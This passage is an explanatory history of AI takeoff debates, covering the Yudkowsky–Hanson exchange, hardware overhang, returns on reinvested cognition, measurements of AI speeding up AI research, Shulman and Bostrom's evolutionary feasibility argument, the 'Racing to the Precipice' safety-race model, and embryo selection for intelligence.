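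Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips. Suppose that human engineers double computing speed every 18 months and are then replaced by minds running on the computers they design. After the first doubling, these minds think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5 months, and so on. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches 36 months. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that a trend produced by engineers working at a constant speed will change when the engineers speed up. He did not believe the 36-month figure itself.

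He also complained that people who take the outside view cannot agree on what to compare AI with. Hanson compared it with farming and industry, Ray Kurzweil with Moore's Law, and someone online with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has yet come true.

Both criticisms have some merit. Four transitions spread over 600 million years are very little evidence for an estimate as precise as a doubling time of a week to a month. But Yudkowsky's approach hardly constrains the timing, since he allowed for anything from seconds to years, and he conceded that his model made only "vague qualitative predictions".

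### What if software is the last missing piece?

Shulman wrote two guest posts for the 2008 debate, both about brain emulation. He and Sandberg argued in their October 2010 talk in Munich that an intelligence explosion may be more or less sudden depending on when it begins.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from the familiar argument that AI will arrive by 2060 because cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, and somebody will write the software to match within another two decades. Critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it.

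Sandberg summarised the evidence the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Perhaps progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten years.

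Suppose the largest AI project can just afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, and the same money buys twice as much computing every two years. If the software is ready now, the project can run one copy today and 32 copies in ten years. If the software takes another 20 years, the amount of computing the project can buy will have doubled ten times, and it can run 1,024 copies on the first day. It could instead run one copy 1,024 times as fast, if the program allows it, and do a year's thinking in less than nine hours.

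Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that optimists about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth explosion.

There is some tension in this argument. AI arrives late because extra researchers add little, but the explosion is sharp partly because the project suddenly gains a thousand extra researchers. If insights have to come in sequence, a thousand copies might not help much more than a thousand people. Faster thinking would help more, since one fast mind could get through the sequence sooner, but it would still have to wait for experiments that take a fixed time.

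Sandberg worried most about a late, sharp takeoff. There would be little time to make the AI safe, and whoever moved first would gain so much that projects would be tempted to cut corners. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later modelled this problem as a race. One remedy was to slow Moore's Law, but Sandberg doubted anyone would want to. Another was to speed up brain emulation, but the Singularity Institute's workshop advised against that a year later.

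The argument spread quickly in Berkeley. Salamon (2011) used it a few months later in her own case for a rapid transition, before she and Luke Muehlhauser wrote their chapter on the intelligence explosion. Opinion about how fast AI would advance did not divide neatly between the institutes. The best-known critic of a sudden, local rise was an FHI associate, but a member of FHI's staff had helped develop one of the stronger arguments for a sudden rise.

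### Returns on reinvested thought

Sandberg also influenced Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In a 2010 survey of models of technological acceleration, Sandberg had found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky quoted this near the start of his report, which he presented on LessWrong as a "hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate with Hanson.

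The report is about what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, by improving its algorithms or obtaining more computing power. The question is how much ability it gains, and how much more it gains by reinvesting that.

Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to *k* new neutrons. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The speed of an intelligence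 explosion would likewise depend on both how much each round of improvement yields and how long it takes.

For a machine whose ability changes its own rate of progress, a simple equation is:

*dI/dt* = *cIʳ*

Here *I* is the AI's ability, *t* is time, *c* sets the initial pace, and *r* measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

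| Value of *r* | Second doubling | First ten doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | About 75 years | Slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | Just under 2 years | Accelerates |

Yudkowsky's Moore's Law example corresponds to *r* = 2. The equation then gives infinite ability after a finite time, so in practice it would stop applying as the AI approached physical limits.

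The first of his three scenarios, the "intelligence fizzle", is harsher than the first row of the table, because an AI's gains increase only with the logarithm of its effort. If a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement, adding those 6 units to the effort raises the result to only about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In the second, "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description was fair. The third is the intelligence explosion.

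Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to evolve. This evidence is indirect because natural selection works very differently from an engineer, and Yudkowsky called the short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

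Other examples suggested diminishing returns. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in its rating. Yudkowsky also suspected that in many fields of science, exponentially more investment produced about the same amount of progress each year. He concluded that no single growth law covered all these cases, and that researchers should look for a causal model compatible with all of them.

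Yudkowsky thought Hanson's model left out the most important possibilities. It increased the number of minds, but he expected faster or larger minds to be worth more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to be worth the most. He argued that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Hanson replied, in response to a draft, that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible, since every model leaves out important factors. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but still thought the omission made Hanson's estimates too low.

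### Grace's measurements

MIRI then asked how quickly algorithms had improved in practice. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on problems where progress is easy to measure:

- **Logic puzzles:** programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5–15 per cent a year in recent competitions.
- **Games:** chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades, and hardware may have supplied about half of the gain. Go programs improved by about one stone, or handicap level, a year.
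- **Factoring:** the largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but the contribution of hardware was unclear.
- **Physics simulations:** about half of the gains came from hardware.
- **Optimisation:** some programs for planning problems that require whole-number answers roughly doubled in speed each year on modern hardware.
- **Machine learning:** gains in percentage accuracy had diminished steeply, although some vision tasks had recently improved faster.

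Overall, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gain. An AI that could improve only its software would still have had a large source of progress, which fits Yudkowsky's scenario. But most improvements were small and added up to a fairly smooth curve over several years, as Hanson's account of thousands of small insights would suggest. Hanson saw an early draft of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and discussed one of its findings before MIRI released it, according to the LessWrong announcement of the study.

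Grace warned that progress may have been unusually fast on problems with good records, partly because researchers use the records to guide their work. Her data were also about human researchers, so they could not show what would happen if the researchers themselves improved. AI Impacts later cautioned that the finding on machine learning took no account of developments after 2013, and that progress in the field had since sped up.

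### AI's share in AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so people can begin to measure the returns that Yudkowsky could only discuss in theory. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

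METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

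*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other methods of analysis put the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

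Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that better software and more computing power each used to supply half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computers stays fixed, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the required increase in labour at about tenfold after allowing for the easiest discoveries being made first.

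Others make very different estimates of how much extra labour speeds up progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold increase in productivity, about ten times the increase it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputed this, arguing that researchers who worked 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. Staff surveys cannot settle the matter. METR (2026) had criticised one that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report for its small sample, its framing, and its reliance on people's estimates of their own gains, which are hard to judge accurately.

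It is also unclear whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. A single rise in the pace could mean that *r* is above 1, or that AI has taken over more of the existing work, which can continue only until AI does all of it. Cotra thought the gains could compound extremely rapidly. The economist Phil Trammell argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling everything that goes into research need not double progress, because two teams may make the same discovery. Sandberg had made a similar point in 2010 about 10,000 researchers.

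Shulman and Sandberg's overhang has returned in a new form too. Today's leading models use about as much hardware as their makers can afford, which by Sandberg's reasoning should make for a softer start. But training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company can run many copies as soon as training ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers, and that software might then improve rapidly on existing chips. Its follow-up, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), called a shortage of computing power for research the best objection to this.

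So far, AI has sped up research inside large companies with many staff and several strong competitors. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to one program outpacing everyone else, though Yudkowsky did expect AI to speed up AI research. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' are.

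## What did Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom conclude in their joint papers?

Carl Shulman worked on three papers with Nick Bostrom while he was a research fellow in Berkeley. In one, they examined how hard it would be to build a machine about as good as people at AI research, which must happen before an intelligence explosion can begin. In another, written with Stuart Armstrong, they modeled what happens to safety when several teams race to build such a machine. In the last, they estimated how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos, which might eventually supply better researchers.

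### Does evolution show that AI is feasible?

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and human brains show that evolution can produce intelligence without planning. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers inferred that engineers could probably produce intelligence too within this century.

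Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two arguments that people tend to conflate. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success suggests that workable designs for intelligence are not extremely rare, so clever engineers should be able to find one by their own methods. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers copy evolution by writing a program that repeatedly varies candidate designs at random and keeps the best. This argument assumes less about the engineers' cleverness, but the method requires a great deal of computing power.

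Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of intelligence. Engineers would not have to repeat the evolution of cells, so the estimate starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons, which would have to be simulated for a billion years.

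The cost of simulating one neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. Still more detail could multiply that by 10,000, while a model that treats groups of neurons as units might need only one operation per neuron per second. To get through a billion years in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The extremes are therefore:

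10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS

10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOPS × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, but the lower figure appears to be a slip, because Shulman and Bostrom's own inputs imply a higher one. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and they wrote that even a century of progress would not close the gap. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring about a 10¹⁵-fold improvement, just enough to reach 10³¹, so their conclusion is right only if the range starts higher.

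They also thought a programmer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution selects for traits such as immune systems as well as intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A programmer could select for intelligence alone, using tests that become steadily harder. The savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they knew of no good way to choose between these figures. They doubted that the savings would be large enough, and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

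Engineers have since made great progress without rerunning evolution. Today's leading models learn by gradually adjusting one large neural network to fit human writing and other data. Training such a model takes less than a billionth of the roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations that a computer running at 10³⁴ FLOPS would perform in a year. This is good evidence that engineers can find shortcuts. We can learn little from it about how hard intelligence is to find by blind search, because the training data come from people whose intelligence had already evolved.

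### Why every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded

Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. But even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, it would still arise somewhere in a large enough universe, and the people there would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors. They would see the same success if intelligence arose on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to record the failure.

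How to allow for such effects is the subject of anthropic reasoning, and philosophers disagree about the rules. Shulman and Bostrom compared two:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA):** you should reason as though chance had picked you out of everyone in your reference class, a group such as all humans or all intelligent beings.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA):** observers should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

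In their example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

With SSA alone, you should consider heads and tails equally likely before you see your room number. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. A number from one to ten is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

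If you add the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels this, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

The same reasoning applies to the coin and to the two hypotheses about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved on either hypothesis, so human existence favours neither. However, if the universe were too small for intelligence to arise anywhere on the hard hypothesis, the existence of any observers would count against that hypothesis. Under SIA, human existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many times more planets with observers like us.

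A factor of that size makes the biological evidence almost irrelevant. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist should be certain that they do. Many people will take such results as a reason to reject SIA.

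SIA favours evolution that is fairly reliable but slow, combined with some later obstacle to space travel, rather than the easiest possible evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, civilisations as late as ours would be rarer, and earlier ones might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved. SIA also raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, because a civilisation with enough computers could create enormous numbers of simulated observers.

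### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Readers who reject SIA need evidence from biology that selection effects cannot explain. Observers are bound to find that each step leading to their own species happened at least once, but not that it happened twice or that other species took similar steps.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not extraordinarily hard, because evolution has followed it more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food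 out of a tube.

Shulman and Bostrom saw limits to this argument. An octopus's brain may use methods that could never be extended to human intelligence, just as a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have required great luck. No other living species has reached human ability, so the argument cannot establish how hard the final stretch was. The lack of such a species is only weak evidence that this stretch was hard, because the first species to build a technological civilisation may prevent others from following.

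The physicist Brandon Carter, however, thought the timing of human evolution suggested that intelligence rarely evolves. Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and intelligence took most of that time to appear. There is no obvious reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared earlier. Carter inferred that it is much longer, and that Earth was one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

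The same approach limits how many "hard steps" there were, meaning steps that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone with one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who open every lock in time, a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone slower ran out of time.

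When *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that do so by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*. If Earth had 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion years left when humans appeared, *t*/*T* is 0.8:

| Hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent |
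| 3 | 51 per cent |
| 7 | 21 per cent |
| 20 | 1 per cent |

Shulman and Bostrom took the 21 per cent figure for seven hard steps from Hanson. It is only mild evidence against seven steps, but twenty steps would be surprising and hundreds almost impossible. They also inferred that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing. The argument for AI therefore depends on where the hard step was. Engineers can ignore it if it was the origin of life, since they do not have to make a living cell, but they may have to solve it too if it was something about the design of neurons.

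Later papers have disagreed about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in "The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare", added the dates of earlier transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, to a similar model. They found that the expected time for such transitions probably exceeds the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many factors of ten. Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025), in "A reassessment of the 'hard-steps' model for the evolution of intelligent life", questioned whether there were any hard steps. They argued that humans may have appeared when they did because the atmosphere took billions of years to accumulate enough oxygen, and that a transition may look unique only because the other lineages that made it died out.

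Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the premise that the evolution of intelligence was not extremely hard, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support.

The paper drew on both institutes. It took its account of Carter's argument from Bostrom's 2002 book on anthropic reasoning, and its figures for the computation needed to simulate neurons from the brain emulation roadmap. Shulman also presented the subject for the Singularity Institute in slides titled *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, where he stressed that the policy implications of AI differ greatly depending on whether it is likely by 2040, by 2100 or only by 3000. The LessWrong announcement, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*,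 recommended the paper to anyone curious about the Singularity Institute's recent work.

### From arms control to a model of the race

If AI is feasible, more than one group will probably try to build it. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) had already considered whether governments could slow this work. Sceptics argued that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, as it had sometimes defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman looked at how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

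Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in a long abstract for *Singularity Hypotheses*, but the full paper did not appear in the book. The abstract lists Armstrong's employer as InhibOx, a drug-discovery company, which is further evidence that he joined FHI's staff only later that year.

They argued that a small lead in AI could matter far more than a small lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and American power did not become overwhelming in the meantime. During an intelligence explosion, a rival trailing by a few months might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Countries would also risk an accidental catastrophe while developing the technology. All of humanity would share that risk, but most of the benefits would go to the winner.

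Agreement would therefore be worth more than it was with nuclear weapons, but harder to enforce. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not rare radioactive material, so inspectors would have to be extraordinarily intrusive. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful for anyone to punish. Shulman and Armstrong saw some hope that early AI systems might help enforce the rules on later ones.

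The abstract described a forthcoming mathematical model in which the danger depends on the number of competitors, luck in development, how much speed they gain by taking more risk, and how much each wants to be first. FHI published the model as a technical report two years later.

### The equilibrium for two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model needs only a few quantities:

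- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, also from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who builds the AI if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

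Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with about that probability. If it accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the team behind. It will therefore stay behind as long as:

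*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. Lower levels of safety can also be stable, but only if the trailing team is more reckless than its own interests justify. Armstrong and his colleagues used the safest stable level.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The other team could beat that only by cutting its safety below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

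To find the average risk, one has to allow for every possible lead. Small leads are more common than large ones, with a probability density of 2(*µ* − Δ)/*µ*² for two teams. Multiplying this by the risk 1 − Δ/*e*, and adding up over all leads smaller than *e*, gives:

risk = *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²), when *µ* is at least *e*

With *µ* = 1, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, at an enmity of 0.5, and two-thirds at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capabilities and for teams that know nobody's. Their formulas give the following risks when *µ* = 1:

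| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it. Extra teams usually raise it too, because the best two of five are likely to be closer in capability than a field of only two, which leaves the leader less room for caution. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and the winner of five is less likely to be weak.

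Less obviously, teams may take more risks when they know their capabilities. If two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know nothing about their own or each other's abilities, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 becomes one percentage point more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a 1 per cent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe. Once they learn their capabilities, some pairs will find that they are nearly level, and the team that is narrowly ahead has to take risks to stay there.

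The paper recommended encouraging teams to merge, share technology and agree on common aims. Secrecy could help in some situations, but it would also make trust harder to build.

### How well does the model fit a real race?

The results depend heavily on enmity (*e*), and the appropriate value is not obvious. If "disaster" means human extinction, few people would think a rival's success equally bad, so *e* should be small. But even a mild preference for winning can create a very large risk. With two fully informed teams and *µ* = 1, an enmity of 0.1 gives a chance of disaster of just under 10 per cent.

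The 2013 model also assumes that every team knows the true risk. Shulman and Armstrong had pointed out in their abstract that the groups with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be most likely to take the lead. Including this effect would generally make the race more dangerous, since a team that underestimates the risk gives up safety too readily.

Other omissions in the 2013 model make the race look worse than it may be. Teams choose their level of safety once and the contest ends with one winner, whereas real companies release one system after another and can learn from failures that fall short of disaster. The model also leaves out the possibility that a team could gain customers by being careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", argued that customers, liability law and regulation give companies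 their own reasons to make products safe.

"To Regulate or Not" (The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2020) modelled a race of many rounds, in which unsafe developers may suffer setbacks or punishment. When somebody could win soon, developers who ignored safety tended to win at society's expense, much as in the 2013 paper. When the race was long, under some conditions society would do better if developers took more risks, so strict rules could do harm. The best policy can therefore depend on the length of the race, which the earlier model ignores.

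The present competition between AI companies partly resembles the 2013 model, whose equilibrium is dangerous when leads are small and information is good. Several companies are close to one another, and they publish test results for AI systems that their rivals can also try. But companies also keep stronger systems private, so nobody knows exactly how far ahead a rival is.

Governments are competing too, as Shulman and Armstrong expected. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND mainly about the United States and China, considers whether the greatest danger lies in a fast race or in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. The 2013 model has no such period, because everyone can tell when a team has won. A government that only suspects its rival is about to win might act on that suspicion, however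 carefully both sides build their AI.

### Choosing among embryos

Shulman and Bostrom's third joint paper was on biology, where FHI already had experience from its early work on human enhancement. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), they estimated what would happen if couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could test their embryos' genes and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

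Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic component of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, calls this conservative and gives 7 to 11 points as the usual range for siblings. The figure of 7.5 follows if additive genetic effects account for half of the variance in IQ and half of that genetic variance occurs among siblings. The genetic variance among siblings is then a quarter of the total variance in IQ, so the standard deviation is half of IQ's 15 points.

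The rest is a question of how far the best of *n* random draws is likely to exceed the average. The chance that all *n* draws from a normal distribution fall below a value *z* is Φ(*z*)*ⁿ*, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that one draw does. The expected maximum, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

*Eₙ* = ∫ *z* · *n* · φ(*z*) · Φ(*z*)*ⁿ*⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the familiar bell curve. For two embryos *E* is 0.564, and for ten it is 1.539. Multiplying 1.539 by 7.5 gives Shulman and Bostrom's gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten.

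This assumes that the test reads the genetic component perfectly. In practice, doctors would use a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. If the score captures a share *R*² of the variation in IQ across the population, and half of that share remains among siblings, the gain becomes:

gain = *Eₙ* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

| Embryos | *Eₙ* | Perfect test (*R*² = 50%) | *R*² = 33% | *R*² = 2% |
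|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 4.2 points | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 4.9 |

Selecting from more embryos brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about seven IQ points, even with a perfect genetic test, and a normal round of IVF produces far fewer than a hundred.

The last column is close to what was possible when the paper came out. According to *SRG 4*, a 2014 guide for a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best genetic studies could then predict only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence or education. This does not refute Shulman and Bostrom, who were estimating the effects of a future technology. Their figure of 11.5 points was an upper limit, not a forecast of the results at any clinic.

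*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extended their analysis with newer data. Common genetic variants seemed to explain at least 33 per cent of the variation in measured intelligence, which would limit the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. The best score available in 2016 would have given about 3 points. Some embryos fail to survive freezing, implantation or pregnancy, and the best one may be among them. After allowing for these losses, the expected gains in two real groups of patients were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

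Later research also found that a score can predict well across a population partly because it picks up differences between families, such as income, which don't help in choosing between two embryos of the same couple. The UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine reports that the most recent score for education accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings and almost none among people of colour. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points, roughly half of Shulman and Bostrom's figure, even with the best predictor that this kind of genetic study could produce.

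Polygenic scores are still improving. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on two groups of siblings and reported direct genetic effects, which do not come from differences between families. Several companies now sell embryo selection based on predictions of anything from disease to intelligence, according to Live Science (2026). Shulman and Bostrom's judgement that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years has held up better than their estimate of 11.5 points.

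### Why MIRI cared about embryos

They thought a related technology, iterated embryo selection, could have much larger effects. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn the cells into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. One generation might take six months or less. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would raise IQ by more than 50 points if every round achieved the full 11.5 points, but the gains would shrink as selection used up the available variation. The process would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so parents would be less closely related to their children.

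MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) said that the institute had first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. A commenter on the LessWrong post *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* later found the technique in a 1998 article on breeding by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher, so MIRI's contribution was probably to see what it could mean for humans.

MIRI was interested because iterated selection might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to make people intelligent enough to substantially change the odds that Friendly AI would come before other kinds. It was unsure whether the odds would improve or worsen. Cleverer people might be wiser and more likely to choose an AI's goals well. But they might also speed up AI in general more than Friendly AI, because the work of making machines capable is easier to divide among many researchers than the work of making them safe.

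The technique still does not exist for humans, and the case for using it to influence AI has weakened over time. A child conceived today would not finish a doctorate until about 2050, so selection could help only if AI that surpasses human researchers were still decades away.

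## What did the joint study of AI predictions find, and what was wrong with it?

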